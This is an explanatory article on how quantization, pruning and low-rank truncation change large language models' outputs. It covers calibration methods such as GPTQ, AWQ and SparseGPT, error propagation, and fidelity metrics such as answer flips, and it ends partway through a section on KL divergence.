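# Compressed neural networks in deployment: how far their outputs drift and what fails first

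## What compression is and why operators use it

Model compression changes a trained neural network's stored numbers so that it needs less memory or computation, with as little loss of quality as possible. Operators of large language models (networks that write text by predicting it piece by piece) routinely compress them because the original files need more memory than most machines have. The operators then run a different set of numbers from the one the developer tested. A compressed copy usually scores close to the original on standard tests, but many of its individual answers can change, and the score can't be used to identify which ones.

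### How a language model picks a word

A weight is a number set during training. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with the smallest possible network, which multiplies an input of 2.0 by a weight of 0.5 to output 1.0. A language model chains billions of these multiplications in layers. The numbers passed from one layer to the next are called activations. Weights stay the same for every user, while activations depend on the input text.

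The network receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. Softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. If three candidate tokens have logits of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, their probabilities are about 52%, 47% and 1%. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one, though many services instead draw at random from the distribution. If a rounding error raises the 4.9 to 5.1, greedy decoding picks that token instead, and the network computes every later token from a different text.

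Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The serving software stores two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, for each earlier token at each attention layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. This key-value cache grows with the length of a conversation and the number of conversations the server handles at once.

### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization means storing weights, activations or cached values as numbers with fewer bits. The hosting company Together AI gives an example with weights between −1.5 and 1.5 and a scale of 0.2. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.2 and stores only the integer multiplier, from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. A weight of 0.47 is stored as 2, and at run time the software multiplies 2 by 0.2 to get 0.4, an error of 0.07.

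Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. According to IEEE's *Model compression*, scattered zeros speed up the network only where the software has special routines for them, whereas removing a whole layer leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any machine.

Low-rank truncation replaces a weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices that keeps only its strongest directions. For example, replacing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a 4,096 by 512 matrix and a 512 by 4,096 matrix cuts the number of weights from 16.8 million to 4.2 million. Researchers have studied the effect of low-rank truncation on individual outputs far less than that of quantization.

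### What an operator gains

A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 13.5 GB at 4 bits, plus overhead. Part of the overhead is the scales. In one common format, every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 14.3 GB. The rest comes from parts of the model that stay at higher precision. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a 4-bit build of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (one with many parallel sub-networks, of which each token uses a few). Only these sub-networks, the routed experts, have 4-bit weights, while the attention projections and the output layer stay at 16 bits. The saving in practice is therefore less than fourfold. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public measurements in which the 14-billion-parameter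 Qwen2.5 shrank from 28.1 GB to 9.8 GB.

Savings of this size can reduce the number of GPUs a model needs. Llama-3.1-70B takes 140 GB at 16 bits, so it needs at least two 80 GB GPUs; at 4 bits its weights take 35 GB and fit on one. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), eliminating traffic between the two GPUs can increase speed more than the quantization itself does. The cache takes memory in addition to the weights; in *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization*, Fayyaz (2026) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama that already occupies about 15 GB without it. Memory saved on weights can hold the cache for longer conversations or more of them.

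How much compression speeds up a model depends on how many requests it serves at once. When a GPU generates text for one user, it must read every weight from memory for each token, so smaller weights make generation faster. With one user, Kadvani and colleagues found 4-bit weights 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast as 16-bit ones. With 256 requests in one batch, the GPU reads the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In that case, 4-bit weights made Gemma 3 12B 2% faster. A busy service that stores weights in 4 bits but still computes in 16 therefore mostly saves memory. Computing in 8 bits should keep some of the speed gain under load, but Kadvani and colleagues found no public timings that test this for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters.

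### The labels

Names for compressed models mix number formats, methods and file types, and a single download can carry several at once.

| Label | Kind of name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | number format | 16-bit floating point, long the usual format for training and release |
| FP8 | number format | 8-bit floating point |
| FP4 (MXFP4, NVFP4) | number format | 4-bit floating point, with one scale per small block of weights |
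| INT4 | number format | one of 16 evenly spaced integers, times a shared scale |
| W4A16 | shorthand | weights in 4 bits, activations in 16 |
| GPTQ, AWQ | method | two procedures that use sample text to limit rounding damage, usually with INT4 |
| GGUF | file type | the single-file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally |
| Q4_K_M | recipe | a fixed mix of number types within a GGUF file |

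A floating-point format uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its values are closer together near zero and farther apart at larger magnitudes, while integer values are evenly spaced. Labels such as Q4_K_M are the easiest to misread. Patodiya (2026) explains in *Broken on Arrival* that such a label refers to a mix of types assigned across the model's tensors (its blocks of weights), not to one bit width.

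### Compressing afterwards, or training for it

Most compression happens after training. Someone rounds the weights of a finished 16-bit model, sometimes using a little sample text to guide the rounding, without training the model further. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the optimizer can compensate for the rounding.

DeepSeek's V4 models show how this works. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights. Before each forward pass, the software rounds that copy to FP4 and expands the result to FP8 for the multiplication. The optimizer then applies the corrections computed from the rounded weights to the 32-bit copy. When the model generates practice answers for reinforcement learning, it runs directly on the FP4 weights so that its behaviour matches the deployed service. DeepSeek introduced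 FP4 only in post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so Together AI overstates when it describes V4 as natively trained in FP4. The model card fits this account, with base models in FP8 and the finished assistants in a mix of FP4 and FP8.

Quantized variants made up more than a quarter of the models in a large sample from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,909 models from a crawl of 28 February 2026, excluding those that were created since September 2025, were very small or had almost no likes. Quantized variants accounted for 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the least-liked four fifths. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers ranked models by downloads, and they suggest that people download quantized copies without liking them. They identified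 these copies by terms such as "gguf" and "4bit" in names and tags, so they could miss models that don't state their format there.

Compression is nearly universal for people who run models on their own machines. Patodiya listed every code-capable build of up to 8 GB from 15 model lines in the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and 291 of the 305 builds were quantized. The size limit favours small files, and one model can appear at a dozen compression levels, so the figure describes what is available rather than what people use.

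It is harder to tell what precision hosted services use. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) recorded the declared precision of 96 OpenRouter endpoints (an endpoint is one host's offer of one model) on 2 October 2026, covering 13 open models. Of these, 39 declared FP8, 12 FP4, 2 INT4 and 12 a 16-bit format. The other 31 declared nothing, for which OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* has the value "unknown". So of the 65 endpoints that declared a precision, 53 declared one below 16 bits. These are the hosts' own statements, and a precision below 16 bits does not prove that the host compressed the model. For example, 12 of the 53 serve DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer released in FP4 and FP8.

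None of these counts distinguishes between the two routes. Together AI says that native low precision is "rapidly becoming the default" for new open-weight models, and several prominent releases use it, including DeepSeek-V4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. Models made by both routes are offered on the same marketplace. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the newsletter writer collectgarbage compared hosts of GLM 5.2 with hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash. GLM 5.2's developer released it in FP8 and third parties later reduced it to FP4, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was trained for FP4 from the start of its post-training.

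### Reference model, build and output drift

The reference model is the uncompressed model that a compressed copy is compared with. A build is one particular compressed copy, defined by its compression method, settings and software. Output drift is any difference between the outputs of a build and those of its reference model on the same inputs, including cases where the build corrects one of the reference model's mistakes.

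The definition should include the settings because they can determine whether a build works at all. Patodiya quantized Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with and without calibration, which uses statistics from sample text to guide the rounding, and kept the source weights, software and mix of number types the same. At three low-bit levels, the uncalibrated builds solved none of 164 programming tasks, while the calibrated builds with the same level names solved between 76 and 113.

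The build only partly determines what users get from a hosted model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's name is not enough to identify the service, since hosts also differ in context limits, protocols and reliability. Outputs can also drift with no change to the weights. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs at the setting that should always pick the most likely token, because the arithmetic shifts slightly with the number of requests a server batches together.

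The term "uncompressed" is awkward for a model that its developer trained and released in FP4 or FP8, because there is no 16-bit original to compare it with. DeepSeek's 32-bit master copy is a poor baseline because it exists to accumulate small corrections, and post-training optimized the rounded weights, not the master copy, to give good answers. The FP8 base model is no better, since a comparison with it would mostly measure the effect of post-training.

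The workable baseline is the checkpoint that the developer released and evaluated, whatever its precision, so "uncompressed" means "as released". Researchers already use this baseline. *GSQ* (2026) compares a 2-bit copy of Kimi-K2.5 with the 4-bit original, and *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), which fits DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash onto a laptop, checks its converted experts against the released FP4 ones. By the same rule, NVIDIA (2026) made a new build when it converted a DeepSeek-V4-Pro release to its own NVFP4 format, because the weights may not match even though both versions are nominally 4-bit. Drift measured from an FP4 release doesn't show how the model would have behaved if DeepSeek had post-trained it in 16 bits, but nobody evaluated or deployed that model.

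Storing a model in more bits also doesn't make it a better reference. Kadvani and colleagues note that BF16 can represent the MXFP4 values in gpt-oss exactly, so a BF16 copy has the same weights in a larger file. On OpenRouter, hosts offer gpt-oss-120b as BF16, FP16, FP8 and FP4. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scored endpoints of this model by their similarity to one BF16 endpoint, and the average was 99.7 out of 100 for the BF16 group and 92.1 for the FP8 group. Because OpenAI released the expert weights in 4 bits, these scores show differences between the services rather than distance from a 16-bit original.

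Some developers publish a model at several precisions. The *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) release, for instance, ranges from BF16 down to INT3. The reference is then whichever version produced the test results that someone wants to rely on, and the choice can matter. *HindsightBench* (2026) audits whether models let knowledge of later events influence decisions about dated situations. Its main effect for Qwen3.6-27B was 19.3 percentage points under FP8, the precision of the reference run. The effect held under 4-bit AWQ but failed the stability check under BF16, the highest of the three precisions, where it fell to 5.6 points with an interval that included zero. This is only one model, and the FP8 and BF16 intervals overlap slightly.

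The test results, safety evaluations and audits in a developer's documentation apply to the model the developer evaluated. An operator who deploys a compressed build is serving a model with different weights, so it is unclear which of those findings still hold.

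## The errors that quantization, pruning and low-rank truncation leave

Quantization changes almost every weight slightly. Pruning in its simplest form deletes some weights and leaves the others unchanged, and low-rank truncation removes some directions from a layer's input. Because these errors differ in form, they do their damage on different inputs. Even so, unrelated methods change about the same number of decisions when they shift the next-token distribution by the same amount.

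### Three errors worked by hand

Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.91, −0.42, 0.07 and 0.31, and 4-bit quantization stores each one as an integer from −7 to 7 times a fixed step. The step must be 0.13 to reach the largest weight. The weights then round to 0.91, −0.39, 0.13 and 0.26, with errors of 0, 0.03, 0.06 and −0.05. No error exceeds half a step, but the smallest weight nearly doubles, from 0.07 to 0.13.

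If weights fall evenly between the grid points, the error for a step $\Delta$ is uniform between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$. Its mean is zero and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

A step of 0.13 gives a variance of 0.0014, or a typical error of about 0.04.

One large weight can make rounding coarser for every other weight in its group. Suppose a fifth weight of 3.5 joins the group. The step must grow to 0.5, and the original four weights become 1.0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their expected squared error rises about fifteenfold, since it grows with the square of the step. To limit this effect, most formats give each small group of weights its own scale. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of 128, so an outlier coarsens the grid for at most 127 other weights.

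Pruning by size would instead set the two smallest of the four weights, 0.07 and 0.31, to zero. The table shows the neuron's output before and after each change.

| Input | Original | Rounded | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1, 10, 1) | 1.50 | 2.08 | 0.49 |

When the last two inputs are zero, the pruned neuron's output matches the original neuron's exactly, while the rounded neuron's is slightly off. When those inputs are nonzero, they have no effect on the pruned neuron's output, however large they get.

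Low-rank truncation works on a whole matrix. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into input directions and gives the factor, or singular value, by which the matrix stretches each one. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

stretches the direction (1, 1) by 4 and the direction (1, −1) by 2. Keeping only the stronger direction gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

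Both matrices turn the input (1, 1) into (4, 4). But the original turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), and the truncated version turns it into (0, 0).

According to the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank one is closer to $W$. Distance here is the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. In general, keeping the $r$ largest singular values gives the closest matrix of rank $r$, at a distance of $\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \dots}$, where the $\sigma$'s are the discarded singular values. In the example, the distance is 2.

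The theorem concerns only the entries of the matrix, regardless of which inputs the layer receives. Suppose the layer receives only (10, −10) and (1, 1). Dropping the singular value 2 changes the output for (10, −10) by (20, −20), an error of length 28.3. Dropping the singular value 4 instead approximates the matrix less well, but it leaves the output for (10, −10) unchanged and changes the output for (1, 1) by (4, 4), an error of length 5.7.

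*A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) extends this picture to whole networks. It describes a trained network as a sum of modes, learned roughly in order of strength, with a "learning frontier" between learned and unlearned ones. In this theory, pruning cuts off the weak tail of the modes. Quantization adds a small random error to each mode, and most of the extra loss comes from modes near the frontier. The theory also predicts that harder tasks suffer more from compression. The derivation assumes power-law spectra and independent Gaussian errors. Zeroing single weights doesn't generally remove a mode, so the account of pruning fits low-rank truncation better than it fits the four-weight neuron.

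### How calibration text steers the choice

Practical methods estimate which inputs matter by running a small sample of text, often 128 passages of about 2,000 tokens, through the model and recording each layer's inputs. If $X$ holds these inputs and $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, the goal is to find a compressed matrix $\widehat{W}$ that makes the output error $\|WX - \widehat{W}X\|^2$ small.

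The mathematics comes from pruning research of the late 1980s, whose history Zheng, Qin and colleagues, in *First-Order Error Matters*, trace. A small change $\delta w$ in the weights changes the loss $E$ by approximately

$$\delta E \approx g\cdot\delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^\top H\,\delta w,$$

where $g$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss) and $H$ is the Hessian (its curvature). Optimal Brain Damage, published in 1989, dropped the first term because a trained network sits near a minimum, and it treated each weight separately. Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, kept the interactions between weights and adjusted the surviving weights after each deletion. If the loss is the output error of one layer, $H = 2XX^\top$, so calibration text alone determines the curvature.

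GPTQ applies this to rounding. As Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, describe it, the software computes $H$ from the calibration inputs and then rounds the matrix one column at a time. After rounding weight $w_q$, it shifts the weights in the same row that it hasn't yet rounded by

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q},$$

which offsets as much of the output error as those weights can. It then rounds the next column, shifts included. Updates stay within a block of 128 columns until the block is complete, which saves memory traffic. The last columns have few or no weights left to absorb their errors.

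*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies the same correction to pruning. It scores each weight by the error its removal would cause after correction, $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$, then zeros the lowest-scoring weights in a block of columns and adjusts the weights to the right. Suppose the third and fourth inputs to the four-weight neuron are always equal in the calibration text. The method can then delete 0.07 and raise 0.31 to 0.38 without changing the output on that text. On OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, it kept accuracy close to the original with up to 60% of the weights removed. Pruning by weight size alone preserved accuracy only up to 10% removal, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

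Wanda (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*) skips the correction. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input over the calibration text, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. If the third input of the four-weight neuron is typically 10 and the others 1, the scores are 0.91, 0.42, 0.70 and 0.31, so Wanda keeps the smallest weight, 0.07, and deletes −0.42 and 0.31. The output for (1, 1, 10, 1) becomes 1.61, much closer to the original 1.50 than the 0.49 in the table. With half the weights of LLaMA-7B deleted, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with pruning by size.

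*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) rescales weights before rounding them. It measures the average size of each input channel, multiplies the weights on large channels by a factor $s$ and divides the matching activations by $s$, which leaves the exact product unchanged. If the largest weight in the group stays the same, the rounding step does too, and the rounding error on that channel becomes $s$ times smaller. AWQ then searches for the scaling strength that gives the smallest output error on the calibration text.

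Keeping a few channels at higher precision helps much more when they are chosen by activation size than by weight size. Lin and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels by activation size, but only to 22.37 when they chose by weight size. Doubling the weights in the important 1% before rounding gave 11.92 with no channels kept at 16 bits. Quadrupling them was slightly worse, because larger weights widen the rounding step for the rest of their group.

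*SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fixes the mismatch between matrix error and output error. It factors the calibration statistics as $XX^\top = SS^\top$ and decomposes $WS$ instead of $W$. It then drops the smallest singular values of $WS$ and multiplies by $S^{-1}$ to undo the multiplication by $S$. Each singular value of $WS$ equals the output error from dropping it. Eckart–Young applies again because the output error is now a plain distance between matrices. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) builds on the same step. For the two-input example above, the singular values are 28.3 and 5.7, so the method drops the direction that causes less output error. With 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters removed, ordinary truncation raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 5.68 to 20,061, while SVD-LLM raised it to 7.94.

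### When real traffic differs from the calibration text

Adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for pruning can increase the error. In the earlier example, SparseGPT deleted a neuron's weight of 0.07 and raised another from 0.31 to 0.38 because their two inputs had always been equal. If the inputs in deployment are 1 and −1, the original weights contribute −0.24, plain deletion gives −0.31, and the corrected version gives −0.38. The correction doubles the error from 0.07 to 0.14.

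Measurements on real models show the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on WikiText-2, the 20% truncation increased perplexity by 40% on that dataset and by 116% on C4, a collection of web text. Lin and colleagues calibrated 3-bit copies of OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested them on both. Compared with calibrating on the same kind of text as the test, calibrating on the other kind raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points for GPTQ and 0.5 to 0.6 for AWQ. AWQ overfits less because it uses only average channel sizes to set its scales.

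Fitting the calibration text more closely can also make a model worse. Zhao and colleagues took 3-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B and made 560 changes to each, one layer at a time, all of which lowered the layer's error on calibration text. Of these, 413 in the AWQ copy and 264 in the GPTQ copy raised perplexity on held-out text from the same source. In a separate test, 18 of 32 such changes raised perplexity even on the calibration text itself, which a mismatch between calibration text and traffic can't explain. Lowering one layer's error doesn't always lower the error in the model's output, so *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) chooses how to round each layer based on the estimated change in the whole model's next-token distribution.

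Zhao and colleagues prove that a matrix with lower calibration error stops being the better one on shifted traffic if its extra error along some permitted direction outweighs its advantage on the calibration text. Adding noise of variance $t$ to the inputs along a direction $u$ raises the expected layer error by $t\,\|(\widehat{W}-W)u\|^2$. Channels that stay near zero during calibration are the main danger, because even large errors in their weights barely affect the output until other text activates them. Penalizing error along the worst direction raised the average accuracy of a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B from 55.8% to 60.2%. At 4 bits the gains were below one point on every model they tried, which suggests that the problem is much smaller there.

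Calibrating on text that resembles the traffic often reduces the errors that pruning leaves. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) replaced web text with reasoning problems and raised a half-pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B from 36.9% to 55% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Their calibration set included problems from GSM8K, so this is a favourable case. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports a 60% higher score on a coding test after calibration on code. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), mathematical text preserved mathematical ability, but the benefit didn't carry over to other fields. Reasoning text that the model had written itself worked best on nearly every test.

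The evidence that the choice of calibration text matters is weaker for quantization. Von Rad and colleagues found no significant gain from calibrating quantized models on reasoning text. *Frequency Matters* (2026), which covers pruning and quantization, found little or no link between the domain of the calibration text and performance in that domain. Scores on a Spanish knowledge test were even higher after calibration on Chinese text. A plausible reason for the difference is that pruning uses calibration to choose which weights to remove entirely, while quantization keeps a rounded version of every weight.

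Benchmark accuracy may also be too narrow a test of calibration data. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that quantizing a model using GPTQ with ordinary WikiText calibration data changed its judgements of whether a question can be answered, compared with the full-precision model. The mix of calibration examples affected these judgements more than the number of examples did.

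Even a perfect sample of user requests would miss some of the contexts a quantized model processes, because the model's own output gradually moves it away from the contexts in the calibration set. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) demonstrates this for models that handle images and text, and calibrates on contexts that the quantized model produces.

### From one layer to the whole network

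The same problem arises inside the network, where each layer's input comes from layers that already contain errors. Wanda and SVD-LLM partly account for this by recomputing activations as they compress successive layers. A method can also adjust each layer to cancel the errors that reach it. *CoreQ* (2026) shows that full cancellation can overfit, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of those errors. It therefore varies the strength of the correction by layer.

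GPTQ's second-order expansion omits the gradient term, but its corrections move the remaining weights away from their trained values, and the gradient is then no longer zero. Zheng and colleagues approximate this gradient from the distance the weights have moved and add it back, scaled by 0.1. At 3 bits, this lowered the WikiText-2 perplexity of Llama-3-8B from 9.86 with GPTQ to 8.32. At 4 bits, both methods scored 6.54, so the omitted term matters mainly when rounding is coarse.

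The gradient also helps explain how average quality can hold steady while individual answers change. Near a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is close to zero, but the gradient for a single prompt usually isn't. A small weight error therefore changes the loss on individual prompts in proportion to the error's size. These increases and decreases largely cancel in the average, leaving a remainder that grows with the square of the error. Whether the error changes which token the model picks depends on how far the original choice led the runner-up.

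Outlier activations make some of these shifts much larger. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few activation dimensions are about 100 times as large as typical ones. An error of 0.06 in a weight shifts the output by 0.06 if the input is 1 and by 6 if it is 100. Outliers also make rounding the activations less accurate. If an 8-bit grid covers values up to 100 in 127 steps, each step is 0.79, so an ordinary activation of 0.3 is rounded to zero. Deleting the outliers would harm the model's predictions, which depend on them.

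### Fixed and fresh error in looped models

Errors that pass from layer to layer could grow at every step. Looped models offer a clean test of this, because they apply the same block of weights to an internal state many times before answering. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (Kolawole, Jim and colleagues, 2026) studied 33 looped models, from small puzzle solvers to language models. Rounding causes a fixed error in these models, since every loop uses the same rounded weights. The paper compared this with fresh error, which is random noise drawn anew at each step.

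Fixed error doesn't accumulate if the loop settles, meaning that its steps shrink towards a resting state. Suppose each loop reduces distances by a factor $L < 1$, and one compressed loop displaces the original resting state by $\delta$. The distance $d$ between the old and new resting states then satisfies $d \le Ld + \delta$, so

$$d \le \frac{\delta}{1-L}.$$

For $L = 0.93$ the shift is at most about 14 times the error of one loop, no matter how long the model runs. Learned loops don't always meet this condition, so Kolawole and colleagues tested this directly by running compressed puzzle solvers far past their usual depth. The gap to full precision widened in none of 22 series when they increased one depth setting, and in one of 22 when they increased another. They don't claim this result for the fastest inner loop, where some gaps widened.

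The exception was DDIM, an image generator whose iterations do not converge. The distance between images from its 4-bit and full-precision versions, measured by the standard FID metric, grew from 40 after 10 steps to 304 after 100.

Whether a looped model fails depends on the size of the error. One puzzle solver's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 2.3% as fresh noise grew, even though such noise has no consistent direction in which to build up. At the smaller noise levels, the benefit of extra loops depended on the type of error. They closed part of the gap in all 30 trials with fresh error. With fixed error, they did so in none of 30 trials on two kinds of puzzle solver and in 5 of 15 on a third, for reasons the researchers couldn't find. Checking for convergence doesn't catch the failure, because a loop can settle on a wrong answer. One collapsed language model reached the wrong state but converged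 481 times more tightly than its full-precision version.

Running the last few loops at higher precision usually repairs a collapsed model. The median collapsed model kept 5% of its full-precision accuracy, and 16 final loops with 8-bit weights restored it to 95%. The language model Huginn answered 3% of GSM8K problems correctly with 3-bit weights, 40% when the second half of its loops ran at full precision, and 42% with no compression. Ordinary language models run each layer only once per token and have no loop to settle, so neither the bound nor the repair applies to them directly.

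### Worst-case bounds and formal verification

For an ordinary network, a guarantee has to follow the error through every layer. Let layer $k$ have weights $W_k$, a compressed version $\widehat{W}_k$ and an error $E_k = \widehat{W}_k - W_k$, and let $h_{k-1}$ be its input in the reference model. If the activation functions never increase distances, the final outputs $f$ and $\hat f$ satisfy

$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\| \le \sum_k \Big(\prod_{j>k}\|\widehat{W}_j\|\Big)\,\|E_k\|\,\|h_{k-1}\|,$$

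where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. Each layer's error passes through all later layers, and the bound assumes that every one of them stretches it as much as it can.

Real layers rarely line up that way. The matrix from the truncation example stretches (1, 1) by 4 and (1, −1) by 2. Follow it with

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which does the reverse. Together they stretch every input by exactly 8, but the product of their norms is 16. After 16 such pairs, or 32 layers, the bound is 65,536 times too large. It also adds up the errors of different layers as if none cancelled. Attention makes matters worse, because its sensitivity depends on the size of its inputs, and a finite bound must first limit those.

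Formal verification gets tighter bounds by proving a statement about one network and a limited range of inputs. If every input to the four-weight neuron lies between −1 and 1, rounding can change the output by at most 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.14, and pruning by at most 0.07 + 0.31 = 0.38. Both limits are exact, because inputs of ±1 with the right signs reach them. A network of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, is harder to verify because each unit can be on or off, which gives $n$ units up to $2^n$ cases. Solvers can rule out many of these cases early, which has made proofs feasible for small classifiers but not for language models with billions of weights.

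Restricting a looped model's design can make it possible to prove general limits on its drift after quantization. Kolawole and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Li, Leong and Chaffey that monotone equilibrium networks, a type of looped model built so that its loop must settle, still settle after quantization. The proof also gives an upper limit on how far the resting state moves. No such proof covers the puzzle solvers in the looped-model study, so Kolawole and colleagues had to measure the solvers' drift.

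## Measuring how far outputs have moved

Nobody can yet prove a useful limit on how far a large language model's outputs drift under compression, so measuring drift requires running the compressed model and the reference model and comparing their outputs. A capability metric, such as accuracy, compares a model's answers with the correct ones. A fidelity metric compares the compressed model's outputs with the reference model's, even where the reference model is wrong, so a compressed model can keep its accuracy and still have poor fidelity.

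### Flips behind a steady score

Suppose a reference model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compressing it turns 40 right answers wrong and 38 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.8%, but 78 answers have flipped, a flip rate of 7.8%. The change in accuracy depends on the difference between the two counts, while the flip rate depends on their sum, so a small change in accuracy is compatible with almost any number of flips.

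If another 20 questions change from one wrong answer to another, accuracy and the count of 78 stay the same, but 98 answers now differ. This proportion, 9.8%, is called churn, a term from research on models that developers retrain and replace.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters and counted flips between each quantized model and its 16-bit reference on seven standard tests. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because two models rarely write exactly the same wrong answer. Including those changes would have raised the flip rate by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

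Dutta and colleagues summarize their results as accuracy changes of 0 to 2% with flips of up to 13.6%. The build with the most flips falls slightly outside that accuracy range. Llama-2-7B chat lost 2.36 points on MMLU under an 8-bit scheme called SmoothQuant, and 13.62% of its answers flipped. Other builds flipped answers with little or no change in accuracy. An 8-bit copy of Yi-6B chat matched the reference model's MMLU accuracy of 62.95%, yet 3.62% of its answers flipped. Llama-2-13B chat lost 0.14 points under 4-bit GPTQ, with 6.49% flipped. The gains and losses nearly balance because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins and so change more often. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations stayed close to the reference throughout, with at most 1.4% of MMLU answers flipped.

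Pruning produced the same pattern. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B one by one, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, while flips rose almost linearly. Flips also rose steadily as they deleted more weights with Wanda.

To test whether flips matter for written answers, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade responses to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The 16-bit Llama-2-70B chat model scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed builds scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Among the larger models, builds with more MMLU flips tended to score lower. But Llama-2-13B chat rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under SmoothQuant, and the researchers attribute such gains to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain part of the drop in the 70B model's scores.

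### Why perplexity has the same blind spot

Perplexity also allows gains on some tokens to offset losses on others. Suppose the reference model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 0.4, and the build gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.16 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 2.5, even though one probability has halved and the other has doubled.

Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for each token of WikiText-2 under four quantization schemes, and the changes were roughly symmetric around zero. They then added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B chat. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of tokens that greedy decoding would predict correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. This demonstration somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a real network rescales its probabilities to sum to one, and after that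 step independent noise tends to raise perplexity. Dutta and colleagues offer the noise only as an analogy for compression.

### KL divergence and total variation

A more detailed fidelity metric compares the whole next-token distribution. If $p$ is the reference model's distribution and $q$ the build's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation are

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|.$$

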